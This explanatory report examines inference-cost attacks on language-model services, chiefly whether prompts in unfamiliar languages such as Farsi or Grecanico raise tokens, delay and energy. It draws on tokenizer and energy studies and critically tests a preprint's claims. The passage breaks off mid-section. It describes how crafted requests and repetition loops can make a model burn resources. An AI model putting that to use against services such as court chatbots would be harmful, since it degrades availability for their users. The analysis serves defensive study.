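# Inference-cost attacks on language model services through unusual-language prompts: energy, economics and detection

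## What is an inference-cost attack, and what does a request cost to run?

An inference-cost attack is a request meant to make an AI service spend more time, energy or money on an answer than it normally would. Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. The attack does harm by using extra resources, even if the reply is good, and the attacker is not trying to obtain data or a forbidden answer. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on object-detection software of the kind that self-driving cars use, and on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The amount of computing a language model does varies greatly between requests. For example, a reply of two thousand words takes far more computing than a reply of ten.

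### From question to answer

Suppose a visitor asks an Italian court's public chatbot when the registry opens. NVIDIA, the chip maker, divides the handling of such a request into submission, queuing, prefill and decode. The question travels over the network to a machine with one or more GPUs (graphics processing units), which carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once and have their own fast memory. That memory holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. If other requests occupy every slot, the new one waits in a queue.

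Before the model processes the question, a fixed program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token is often a word or part of one; NVIDIA's rule of thumb is about 0.75 English words per token. The visitor's question might be 15 tokens. The full prompt is usually much longer, because it also contains the operator's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the system has looked up.

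In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. For each token, it computes intermediate results that later tokens will need and stores them in GPU memory as the key-value (KV) cache. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a working draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes prefill time as roughly proportional to the number of input tokens. With prefix caching, the server can keep the stored results for text that many requests share, such as the court's standing instructions, so it only has to process the new text in each request.

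Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. During decode, the model generates the remaining tokens one at a time, adding each to the text before running again to produce the next. Each step fetches model weights and the growing KV cache from memory to produce just one token, so the usual bottleneck is memory speed, rather than arithmetic as in prefill. Decode stops when the model generates an end-of-sequence token or when the answer reaches the output cap, the maximum number of tokens allowed for one request. Nobody knows in advance exactly when the model will generate the end-of-sequence token.

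Processing one user's request at a time would leave most of the GPU idle while it fetches the model's weights, so servers run many requests through the model together, which is called batching. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) describes continuous batching, in which a new request replaces a finished one while the others keep running. As the batch grows, power draw rises much less than output, so each token takes less energy, until the KV caches of the active requests fill the memory. A long request therefore also burdens other users, because it holds memory that their requests could have used.

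Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. Gaikwad includes network delay, authentication, admission control, queueing and prefill. Prefill makes up most of TTFT for short prompts on a quiet server, but queueing may make up most of it on a busy one. NVIDIA and AWS Labs' *Key metrics for benchmarking LLMs* list only queueing, prefill and network delay. None of the three sources includes the time to load the model into memory, presumably because a large service does that long before the request arrives.

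On a small private installation, loading can swamp everything else. Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own machine, unloads an idle model after five minutes by default, and it reports loading time, prompt time and generation time as separate figures. A sample response in Ollama's documentation shows a request that took 10.7 seconds in all:

| Stage | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the model | none | 6.34 s |
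| Processing the prompt | 26 | 0.13 s |
| Generating the answer | 259 | 4.23 s |

The first token could not appear for about 6.5 seconds, and processing the prompt accounts for 2% of that wait. If the same question had been split into twice as many tokens, processing it at the same rate would have added another 0.13 seconds. Someone measuring time to first token (TTFT) from outside the service cannot tell which stage was slow. An operator running vLLM, a widely used server program, can find out because it records queue time, prefill time, decode time, TTFT and total time separately.

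### Costlier requests instead of more requests

*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) uses the term "inference cost attacks" for inputs that malicious users craft to make a model use more energy and respond more slowly. Other researchers call these energy-latency, sponge, slowdown or latency attacks. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who in 2021 introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to soak up energy and time. Earlier security research on neural networks dealt mostly with wrong answers and leaked data, and paid little attention to keeping services available.

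An inference-cost attack exploits the computation a service performs for each request. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey published in September, that one well-formed request of ordinary size can trigger disproportionate computation, and so may pass filters that count requests or bytes. The more familiar flooding attack sends so many requests, or such large ones, that bandwidth or connections run out, and operators respond by limiting the request rate and filtering traffic.

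The survey's closest comparison from older software is the algorithmic-complexity attack. A hash table normally finds an entry in about one step because it spreads entries over many slots. If an attacker chooses entries that all fall into the same slot, every lookup has to search through all of them. A short string can similarly force some programs that match text against a pattern to try an enormous number of combinations. In both cases, the input looks small and valid, and the program works as designed but does far more computation than usual.

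Attacks on language models usually increase the work more gradually than attacks on hash tables, where it can grow with the square of the number of entries. Gu and colleagues point out that the number of generation steps is proportional to the length of the answer, so an attacker gains mainly by causing more steps. A chatbot that writes ten times as many tokens does closer to ten times the work, plus some extra for the longer KV cache. Both kinds of attack get past a traffic filter in the same way, but the hash table comparison is a poor guide to how large the damage will be.

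Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, also use the word "disproportionate" in their definition, which makes the choice of baseline important. Gu and colleagues divide the cost of the attacking request by the median cost of harmless requests that match it in task, length, model, hardware and load. They treat oversized inputs and inherently hard questions separately, because those raise the work without any hidden asymmetry. For questions in other languages, the result can depend on how length is matched. A Farsi question may match an English one in characters or in meaning and still be twice as long in tokens. Matching the two by characters will show extra work, while matching by tokens may show only that the prompt is longer.

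The ratio to a harmless request also leaves out what the attacker spent. An amplification factor, in the sense borrowed from network security, puts that in: it divides the victim's extra cost by the attacker's effort. The units need stating every time, since watt-hours per kilobyte sent and euros lost per euro spent answer different questions. (Gu and colleagues use the same name for their ratio to a harmless request, and they recommend reporting the attacker's effort beside it.)

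### What "out of distribution" can mean

Machine-learning researchers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike the data the model learned from. Giovanni Battista Caria's *AI_Bleeding* (2026), a preprint that presents questions in unusual languages as a means of attack, applies the phrase to both Farsi and Grecanico, a variety of Greek spoken in southern Italy. The two languages differ in almost every respect that could affect a server, and the phrase conflates properties that are better treated separately.

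One is rarity in the training data. *A Referee Report on AI_Bleeding* (2026), a sharply critical review on a personal blog, quotes the preprint's figure of fewer than 10,000 Grecanico speakers. Hardly any text in Grecanico can have reached a training set. Farsi is much less common than English in such data but is not rare in that sense, since it has tens of millions of speakers and a great deal of writing online. Rarity also doesn't determine how well a model handles a language. TechRadar's *'A transformative moment'* reports a test in which Google's Gemini Pro scored above 4.5 out of 5 in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, as an example of strong results with little training data. Caria also tried a dialect of Apulia, which he chose because it barely appears in written sources, and found no appreciable rise in TTFT.

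Anyone can check how many tokens a text splits into by passing it through the tokenizer, without running the model. The review quotes the preprint's range for a Farsi sentence as 180 to 250 tokens, compared with 80 to 120 for English. The tokenization premium, which is the ratio of the tokens a text needs in one language to the tokens it needs in English, is therefore about two for Farsi. Grecanico is rarer than Farsi but does not necessarily have a higher premium, because its writers mostly use Latin letters and a tokenizer can reuse fragments it already has for Italian or English.

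The last property, whether a language is unexpected, depends on the deployment. The court's chatbot expects Italian, so a question in English is unexpected, even though English is abundant in training data and needs few tokens. Farsi is also unexpected, and it needs more tokens. Grecanico would be unexpected in Milan, but a court in Reggio Calabria, where its speakers live, might reasonably plan for it. A filter that checks the language of a question measures only whether that language is expected, which doesn't reliably indicate how much work the GPU will do.

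Token count, rarity and unexpectedness lead to different predictions about cost. If token count drives the cost, a Farsi prompt should cost about as much as an English prompt with the same number of tokens, and a Grecanico prompt should cost more only to the extent that its text splits into more tokens. If rarity has its own effect, the Grecanico prompt should cost more even when the token counts are equal. Unexpectedness alone gives no reason to expect a higher or lower computing cost.

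### Costs that move separately

"More expensive" is just as loose. At least five quantities could rise:

| Quantity | Usual unit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TTFT | milliseconds | Network, queue, prefill, and model loading where it occurs |
| Total time | seconds | TTFT plus the decoding of the whole answer |
| Energy per request | watt-hours or joules | The request's share of the electricity that the hardware draws |
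| Energy per token | joules per token | Energy divided by the number of tokens |
| Money | euros or dollars | The provider's spending, or the customer's bill |

TTFT can rise sharply while total time barely changes, because decode often takes up most of a request. Waiting in a queue delays the answer without adding any computation. Average time per token can also mislead, because it can rise when a request gets shorter. In the Ollama sample, excluding loading, the prompt and answer together took 4.36 seconds, or 16.8 milliseconds per token of the answer. If the answer had stopped after 100 tokens at the same speed, the total would have fallen 60%, to 1.76 seconds, but the time per token would have risen 5%, to 17.6 milliseconds, because the fixed time spent on the prompt would be spread over fewer tokens. Gaikwad warns against reporting this kind of average as the only measure of delay. *A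 Referee Report on AI_Bleeding* points out the same pattern in *AI_Bleeding*, where time per output token rose while average total time fell.

Running time is also an unreliable measure of energy. Yang and Armour ran the same models on several machines and found that the GB10, a small desktop system, took substantially longer than a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, but used only 0.53 to 0.62 times as much energy. The GB10 draws far less power, though part of the gap may come from the meters, since its reading covers the GPU's own supply and the other covers the whole board. Token counts are unreliable too. Across pairs of models, they gave the wrong energy ranking in 18 to 24% of cases, and two models with nearly identical counts differed in energy by a factor of 23. An attacker faces one model at a time, but even for a single model, batch size can change the energy per token several-fold,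 so the same question may take much more energy on an idle machine than on a busy one. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, observe that public estimates of energy per query often overlook how efficiently large systems run. A measurement from a single private machine therefore can't be applied directly to a data centre.

The price of a request need not track the energy it uses. Providers commonly charge by the token, with a higher rate for output than for input. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, gives the example of a request with 94 input tokens at $0.05 per million and 80 output tokens at $0.45 per million, which comes to about $0.00004. The input accounts for less than an eighth of the total, so doubling it would add about 12% to the bill, regardless of how much the electricity use changed. The provider's own cost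 also depends on how it runs the model. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* treats serving as a trade-off between speed and cost, in which the same answer costs more to produce quickly than slowly.

*AI_Bleeding*, which Caria posted on 2 June 2026, claims that text in languages absent from the training data makes a model consume "disproportionate GPU resources without failing or refusing". The online announcement, *New preprint*, adds that the method needs no software vulnerability, does not show up in traffic volume and "evades all standard detection". It lists court chatbots on fixed budgets among the services most at risk. The preprint's abstract attributes two increases to language, one in time to first token (TTFT) and one in a normalised cost, which is the total time divided by the number of output tokens. Both increases come from a self-hosted installation of one model,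 Llama 3.

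## How many more tokens do unfamiliar languages take?

Languages written in Latin letters mostly take 1.3 to 3 times as many tokens as English for the same content. Text in a few scripts that tokenizers barely cover takes up to nine times as many. The ratio depends on the tokenizer as well as the language, because developers fix a tokenizer's vocabulary before training the model.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

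Many language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from very small pieces of text and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often. Suppose a sample text contains "court" five times, "courts" twice and "short" three times. At the start, every letter is a separate token.

1. The pair "r" and "t" occurs ten times, more than any other, so BPE adds "rt" to the vocabulary.
2. Three pairs now occur seven times each. BPE takes the first of them, "c" and "o", and adds "co".
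3. It joins "co" and "u" into "cou".
4. It joins "cou" and "rt" into "court".

After these four merges, "court" takes one token, "courts" takes two and "short" still takes four ("s", "h", "o", "rt"). The finished tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so "port" becomes "p", "o", "rt". Real vocabularies hold roughly 100,000 to 260,000 tokens. Developers build them from very large text samples dominated by English and a few other languages, so those languages get most of the long tokens.

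Computers store text as bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Persian letter two and an Ethiopic or Thai letter three. A byte-level tokenizer starts from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters, so it can represent any text, but it uses one token per byte where it has learned no merges. The Persian word for "court" has six letters, or twelve bytes, so the toy tokenizer above would split it into twelve tokens, compared with one for the English word. Real tokenizers do better because the web has plenty of Persian. They do much worse with N'Ko, an alphabet for the Manding languages of West Africa, because the samples they learn from contain hardly any N'Ko text.

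### Fertility and premium

Researchers describe how finely a tokenizer cuts a language by its fertility:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

English has a fertility of about 1.22 on the tokenizer of GPT-5. In the same notation, the tokenization premium is:

premium = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English

Measuring how many more tokens a language takes requires parallel texts, which are translations of the same sentences. Comparing Amharic news with English chat, for example, would mix the effect of language with the effects of topic, length and style.

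Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, divide total tokens in this way. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, divides one fertility by the other, which gives the same result only if both versions have the same number of words:

ratio of total tokens = ratio of fertilities × (words in the language ÷ words in English)

One Zulu word often expresses what takes several words in English, so a per-word comparison can overstate the total number of tokens. Somide finds that Zulu takes 2.26 times as many tokens per word as English on the GPT-5 tokenizer, but if the Zulu translation had 30% fewer words, it would need only 1.58 times as many tokens in total. For Yoruba, the per-word figure may be too low. Somide's is 1.85, while Roy and colleagues find 2.37 times as many tokens per text on the same tokenizer. However, their 120 texts are programming explanations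 machine-translated into Yoruba, and they average the ratios of individual texts, so a three-word error message counts as much as a long paragraph.

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues reported that the same content could take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia and colleagues showed across 22 languages how this disparity raises bills when providers charge by the token. Both studies predate the tokenizers of current models.

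### What The African Language Tax measured

Somide ran eleven tokenizers over professional translations of about a thousand sentences in 19 African languages, and measured a twentieth language, Nigerian Pidgin, on news text. All 19 languages took more tokens than English on every tokenizer (209 combinations). The lowest ratio was 1.29 times as many tokens as English, for Swahili on the tokenizer of BLOOM, an older multilingual model. On the GPT-5 tokenizer, the median ratio was 1.88, with Hausa lowest at 1.35, Amharic at 7.4 and N'Ko highest at 8.92.

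These values from Somide show how the premium changes with the tokenizer:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.72 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.69 |
| Swahili | 2.02 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.35 | 2.15 | 2.07 | 2.34 |
| Zulu | 2.90 | 2.26 | 2.87 | 2.58 | 2.59 | 2.87 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.37 | 9.67 | 3.05 | 2.47 | 5.16 |
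| N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.82 | 8.86 | 8.73 | 5.96 |

Newer tokenizers have helped Amharic most. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens and trained on far more multilingual text, and the Amharic premium fell by two thirds. A larger vocabulary alone doesn't ensure a low premium. Gemma 4 has the largest vocabulary of the eleven tokenizers, about 262,000 tokens, and still needs 8.73 times as many tokens for N'Ko as for English. Qwen 3, with a vocabulary of 152,000, needs 5.96 times as many, presumably because its vocabulary includes some N'Ko pieces. Averaged over all the languages, the premium ranges from 3.31 on the GPT-4 tokenizer to 2.38 on Gemma 4's.

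Somide repeated the count on a second collection of sentences, all taken from the first, and found almost exactly the same premiums, with a correlation of 0.9998. Because the sentences overlap, this is weaker support than the correlation suggests. The news texts are a better check, and the correlation there is still 0.998, though they cover only twelve of the languages.

Somide's results also suggest that a language can be rare in training data without taking many tokens. Wolof has a premium of only 1.52, but GPT-4o averaged 37% on three benchmarks in it, compared with 59% in Amharic, which has a premium of 7.4. Across 15 languages, Somide found practically no correlation between premium and accuracy. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 pairings of a model with a school or law subject, and 12 of the 50 results remained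 significant after correction for multiple testing. None of those 12 involved GPT-4o, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Lundin and colleagues also caution that languages with high fertility tend to have less training data, and their method can't separate the two influences.

None of these measurements includes Farsi or Grecanico, the two main examples in Caria's preprint. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, Arabic, which shares most of its letters with Farsi, took 1.44 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, 1.70 times as many with Qwen2.5's, and 3.86 times as many with the tokenizer of Mistral-7B, an older open model. Llama 3.1 is from the same family as the model Caria tested. With its tokenizer, African languages in Latin script range from about 1.6 for Afrikaans to 2.9 for Zulu. Grecanico probably falls in or near that range, far below Amharic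 at 9.67.

### The one-token-per-byte ceiling

A byte-level tokenizer begins with one token for each byte, and every merge replaces two tokens with one. The number of tokens can therefore only fall from there, and a text never produces more tokens than it has bytes. A message of 3 KB cannot exceed about 3,000 tokens in any language or script. (The software adds a few marker tokens around each message, which don't change the picture.)

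English averages about four bytes per token, so 3 KB of English makes about 750 input tokens. Changing the language can at most quadruple the input tokens for the same number of bytes, because each token covers at least one byte.

N'Ko seems to reach this limit. Nine of Somide's eleven tokenizers produced between 10.864 and 10.869 tokens per N'Ko word, even though their vocabularies range from about 100,000 to 255,000 tokens. This agreement is hard to explain unless all nine split the text into single bytes.

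The N'Ko premium of 8.92 can exceed four because the same sentence also takes more bytes in N'Ko than in English:

premium = (bytes in the language ÷ bytes in English) × (English bytes per token ÷ the language's bytes per token)

English takes four bytes per token and N'Ko takes one, so N'Ko produces four times as many tokens per kilobyte. It produces nine times as many per sentence because the same sentence also takes a little over twice as many bytes in N'Ko. An amplification factor measured in tokens per kilobyte sent should use the fourfold figure. A service that limits messages by characters instead of bytes lets an attacker send more data, since 3,000 Ethiopic characters occupy 9,000 bytes.

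*One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes how developers removed the disparity in bytes per token by converting a 27-billion-parameter model to read and write single bytes. With that model, three kilobytes of text becomes about 3,000 tokens, even in English.

The ceiling covers only the user's text, not the rest of the prompt, but the user's choice of language doesn't lengthen the operator's instructions. The answer has no comparable limit, since a 100-byte question can lead to one line or thousands of tokens.

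### Longer encoding or longer reasoning?

An answer in another language can take more tokens for two reasons. The tokenizer may need more tokens to write the same words, or the model may write more. If the model keeps to one language, the two multiply:

ratio of output tokens = premium × ratio of content

Suppose an English answer takes 300 tokens. In a language with a premium of two, the same answer takes 600. If the model also reasons at twice the length, the total is 1,200. Only the second doubling would be a reaction to an unfamiliar language, since the first is predictable from the tokenizer.

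In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude on 25 multiple-choice questions from PISA, the international school tests, in official translations into 43 languages. They varied how much reasoning each model did and repeated every question five times. Thai stood out for Claude, taking 2.71 times as many input tokens as English and 2.01 times as many output tokens. GPT's highest input ratio was 1.84, for Greek, and its highest output ratio was 1.51, for Icelandic.

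Claude's input and output token counts had a correlation of 0.95 across languages. Sapenov and Savelka take this as a sign that languages that take more input tokens also lead to longer reasoning. But the counts would also rise together if the reasoning stayed the same length, because a language that needs more tokens for the question also needs more for the answer. The Thai figures even suggest shorter reasoning. If Claude had written the equivalent of its English answers in Thai, it would have used about 2.71 times as many output tokens. It used 2.01 times as many, so either it wrote about a quarter less or it wrote part of the text in a language that needs fewer tokens.

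The second explanation is plausible, because Claude did not always reason in the language of the question. It reasoned in Russian in one run of a Kazakh question and in Kazakh in another run of the same question, and it reasoned partly in English on a different Kazakh question. GPT's input and output token counts were only weakly correlated (0.33). GPT was instructed to show only the letter of its answer, so nearly all its output tokens were hidden reasoning, and outsiders can't check what language that reasoning was in.

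Reasoning effort and question difficulty affected output length much more than language did. Moving GPT from low to high reasoning effort multiplied its output by 6.4. It used an average of 49 output tokens on the easiest questions and 475 on the hardest, although the hardest questions were shorter. A hard question in English can therefore easily cost more than an easy one in Icelandic.

Agents, which complete a task over many steps by calling other programs, offer more ways for a language to add work. Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *BABELARENA*, translated 699 agent tasks into 23 languages and ran five leading models on them. On one set of tasks, such as ordering food or booking travel, they compared the agents' consumption with English. The table gives the range across the five models for eight languages with few resources, among them Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Kazakh:

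| Quantity | Multiple of the English figure |
|---|---|
| Fixed text in the prompt | 1.89 to 2.51 |
| All input tokens | 1.69 to 2.06 |
| All output tokens | 1.15 to 1.66 |
| Turns taken by the agent | 0.97 to 1.16 |

The fixed text is a translation of the same instructions, so its row reflects almost entirely the tokenization premium. For every model, output grew less than the fixed text did, and the number of turns hardly changed. The agents did about the same work but used more tokens to do it. However, Qwen-3.7-Max used 22% fewer input tokens in the better-resourced languages than in English.

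In shopping tasks, by contrast, the same eight languages took 1.14 to 1.71 times as many turns as English and 1.31 to 1.80 times as many calls to other programs. Kuang and colleagues suspect that search terms in these languages matched the product catalogue poorly, so the agents kept rephrasing and searching again. On each extra turn, the model processes the growing history again, at the higher token count. These turns are real additional work, but they come from combining the language with a search tool, so a chatbot that answers from a fixed set of instructions would not need them. Translation quality was somewhat lower for these languages, which may also have contributed.

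The best evidence that models reason longer in poorly covered languages comes from translation. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) measured a language's coverage as the share of a model's vocabulary that appears in 3,000 sentences of that language. The Arabic sentences, for example, used 2,469 of one Qwen model's 151,669 tokens, or 1.63%. Reasoning models wrote more reasoning tokens when translating into languages with low coverage. The correlation between coverage and the number of reasoning tokens was −0.26 for the first four models and −0.30 for two others that they tested as a check.

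These correlations are weak, with coverage accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in reasoning length. Encoding may also explain part of the effect, because a model that drafts a Tamil translation while reasoning uses the extra tokens Tamil requires in each draft. Longer reasoning was associated with better translations in the Qwen3 models but worse ones in DeepSeek's, so the additional tokens did not reliably improve the result.

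### Answers that don't stop, and answers that stop early

The largest possible increase in tokens occurs when a model fails to end its answer. Models sometimes start repeating a phrase, and each repetition makes the next one more likely. Zhang and colleagues describe such phrases as states that the model enters easily and rarely leaves, so it never reaches its end-of-sequence token. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) documents loops that begin early in an answer and continue until the output cap. If a 200-token answer grows to fill a 4,000-token cap, the increase is twentyfold, which is larger than any recorded tokenization premium.

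There are signs that an unfamiliar language can make this more likely, but no good estimate of how often. In *Compositional Translation*, Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2025) had models translate English into languages such as Fijian, Lao and Tsonga. They limited the length of each output and routinely deleted repeated word pairs from the ends of translations, which suggests that they knew of the problem but does not show how often it occurred. In the agent tests, unproductive loops made up a larger share of failed runs in Thai and Tamil than in English and Chinese, though the agent was repeating its actions and not necessarily a phrase.

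*One Byte, One Token* reports how often a model repeated itself in Chinese. On a long task with a very long prompt, the original model did so in 2 of 10 attempts. After the conversion to bytes, repetition in Chinese reasoning became more frequent, which the developers attribute partly to a smaller amount of Chinese training text. Further training on 200 clean examples reduced the rate on the long task from 20% to zero. Ten attempts are very few, and Chinese is not a rare language, but the direction of the change fits the idea that a model is more prone to loops in a language when it has less training text in it. It also means that a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the rate on another.

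An unfamiliar language can also shorten the answer. A model that doesn't understand the question may apologise in a sentence or ask the user to rephrase. At the N'Ko premium of about nine, a refusal that needs 25 tokens in English would take about 225, which is still fewer than an ordinary English answer of 300. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Caria claims in a preprint that the model did not refuse, but average total time fell in the results, as it would if answers had become shorter.

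Models also switch to English. Kuang and colleagues found that all five models kept to the user's language throughout a task less often in low-resource languages than in well-resourced ones. In a sample of 2,000 runs where the agent did not keep to the user's language, 91% of the switches were to English. An English answer has no tokenization premium, so if it is of ordinary length, only the question takes extra tokens.

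## How do extra tokens turn into delay and energy?

An extra token in the prompt adds far less delay and energy than an extra token in the answer. On a GPU that handles one request at a time, generating one output token takes about as much energy as processing 150 input tokens. Splitting a question into three times as many tokens therefore adds only a few percent to the energy of an ordinary request. The difference is smaller on busy servers, and a prompt of tens of thousands of tokens can use more energy than the answer.

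### The arithmetic of prefill

In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights, also called parameters. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so prefill needs about two operations per parameter per token. The model also has to compare the tokens with one another, a step called attention, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt length. For a prompt of n tokens:

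operations ≈ 2 × parameters × n + 4 × layers × width × n²

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token inside each layer. Llama 3 8B, from the same family as the model in Caria's preprint, has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Its prefill therefore takes about 16 billion × n operations for the parameters and 524,288 × n² for attention:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Parameter operations (trillions) | Attention operations (trillions) | Attention as a share of parameter operations |
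|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.005 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.52 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 160 | 52 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 1,600 | 5,243 | 328% |

Attention requires as much computation as the rest of the model at about 30,500 tokens. Attention only needs to compare each token with the tokens before it, so software that skips the other comparisons halves the figures in the attention column and moves that point to about 61,000 tokens.

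For an ordinary question, the quadratic part of prefill computation hardly matters. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens multiplies the operations by 2.06, whereas purely quadratic growth would multiply them by four. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention dominates prefill only above 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. It also reports that, between about 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, prefill time rose almost linearly with the number of uncached tokens.

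For very short prompts, prefill time grows more slowly than the number of tokens, because the GPU needs a minimum time to fetch all the model's weights from memory, even for a handful of tokens. Wang and colleagues tested a model with 32 billion parameters on one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU from 2020. Prefill took 46 milliseconds for 64 tokens and 1.24 seconds for 4,096 tokens, which is about 27 times as long for 64 times as many tokens. If the court visitor's question grew from 15 to 30 tokens, the difference in prefill time would be very hard to detect.

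### Energy for short prompts

Wang and colleagues also measured energy on a single A100, subtracting what the GPU draws when idle. With the answer fixed at 256 tokens, they lengthened the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens, and the total stayed within 2% of 440 joules (J). They then fixed the prompt at 64 tokens and varied the answer, which gave a nearly perfect straight line:

energy in joules = 1.72 × output tokens − 6.48

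The paper does not state the model or batch size for these two tests. Its separate fit of energy against model size gives 432 J for a 7-billion-parameter model, so the tests probably used the Qwen2.5 model of that size.

On this line, a 300-token answer takes about 510 J and a 900-token answer takes 1,542 J. The first test suggests that tripling only the prompt, say from 100 to 300 tokens, would change the energy by no more than about 10 J. A language with a tokenization premium of three can therefore triple the energy of a request, but only if the model also answers in that language and writes as much as it would in English.

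The line gives a negative energy for answers of fewer than four tokens, and it underestimates the energy for very long ones because the model has to process a longer history for each new token. *Towards Green AI* (Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) found that the last token of a 2,000-token answer took up to 20% more energy than the first. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200, a newer GPU, with 16 requests in a batch. The average energy per output token rose from 0.55 J for 128-token answers to 2.36 J for 8,192-token answers. An answer of 900 tokens is short enough for the estimate of 1,542 J to be roughly right.

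The flat result for longer prompts probably misses a small increase in energy. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second in the number format that Wang and colleagues used, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs at least a tenth of a second to process 2,048 tokens. At around 300 watts, that uses roughly 25 to 30 J, or about 6% of the total. They sampled the power once every tenth of a second, so they could easily have missed much of such a short burst.

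Solovyeva and Castor's tests on programming tasks nearly isolate the effect of a longer prompt. They ran the 6.7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Coder on an A10, a smaller NVIDIA GPU, one request at a time. Adding two worked examples to the instructions lengthened the average prompt from 162 to 586 tokens, while the answers stayed at 300 tokens. This 3.6-fold increase in input tokens raised energy use by 6%, from 1,567 to 1,664 J.

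Most of that increase came during decode. Prefill took about 17 J more, while generating the 300 tokens took nearly 80 J more because the model had to process a longer prompt at every step. The size of this effect varies by model. When the prompts grew to several thousand tokens, the energy used for the first tokens in decode rose by about half for CodeLlama-7B but by only 1.3% for Phi4-4B.

*Green Prompting* (Adamska, Smirnova and colleagues, 2025) covers 297,000 requests to three 7-billion-parameter models on an A100. Energy use correlated at 0.9 with answer length but only at 0.08 to 0.19 with prompt length. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because prompt length varied with the task. For example, a long film review might need only the answer "positive" or "negative", which would hide some of the energy used to process the review.

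### When long prompts matter

Prefill can use most of the energy when a long prompt gets a short answer. Solovyeva and Castor gave ten models 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of program code and limited the answers to ten tokens. Prefill then accounted for 65 to 84% of the energy, compared with less than 4% for their short prompts with answers of up to 300 tokens. When they allowed answers of up to 300 tokens to the long prompts, prefill's share fell to between 5 and 23%.

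Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, make the strongest case for counting input tokens. They tested prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens on Mistral-Small-2603, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks and so uses about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters at a time. Each prompt began with a random number, which prevented the server from reusing results from earlier requests. On two H200 GPUs with one request at a time, they fitted this formula, where I is the number of input tokens and O the number of output tokens:

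energy in watt-hours = 0.0766 + 0.00000347 × I + 0.0000000000997 × I² + 0.000567 × O + 0.00000000859 × I × O

One output token adds as much energy as 163 input tokens, if the terms that grow with context are left out. The square term overtakes the linear input term at about 35,000 tokens, close to the 30,500 from the operation count above, though the two models are built differently. For a 500-token answer, the formula gives:

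| Input tokens | Energy (watt-hours) | Share from processing the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 1.00 | 42% |
| 100,000 | 2.13 | 63% |
| 200,000 | 5.90 | 79% |

These results are consistent with the flat line from the A100, because Wang and colleagues tested prompts only up to 2,048 input tokens, while Krupp and colleagues started at 10,000. Even at 10,000 tokens, the prompt accounted for only a tenth of the energy. Prompts this long are common for software agents and systems that search documents, but people typing questions into a chatbot will rarely come close to that length.

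The similarly titled *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that input tokens remain negligible even beyond 100,000. Its tests used prompts of up to 112,000 tokens on an A100. With vLLM, an output token of Llama 3.1 8B took 750 to 850 times as much energy as an input token. However, the reported 3.54 seconds for vLLM to process the 112,000 tokens is too short for an A100. Even without attention, this prompt needs about 1.8 quadrillion operations, which would take an A100 at least 5.7 seconds at full speed.

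Prefix caching is the most likely explanation. Ruf and Detyniecki built their prompts by repeating the same text and ran a warm-up before measuring, so vLLM may have reused stored results. They also tested a simpler program, Hugging Face Transformers, which took 25.5 seconds and 7,600 J for the same prompt, a physically possible speed. With this program, an output token used roughly 155 to 220 times as much energy as an input token, a range that includes Krupp and colleagues' figure of 163.

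### Why busy servers narrow the gap

All these ratios come from machines that probably handled one request at a time. A commercial service runs many together, which makes output tokens much cheaper but does little for input tokens. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, explain the effect through the data that the GPU reads for each output token:

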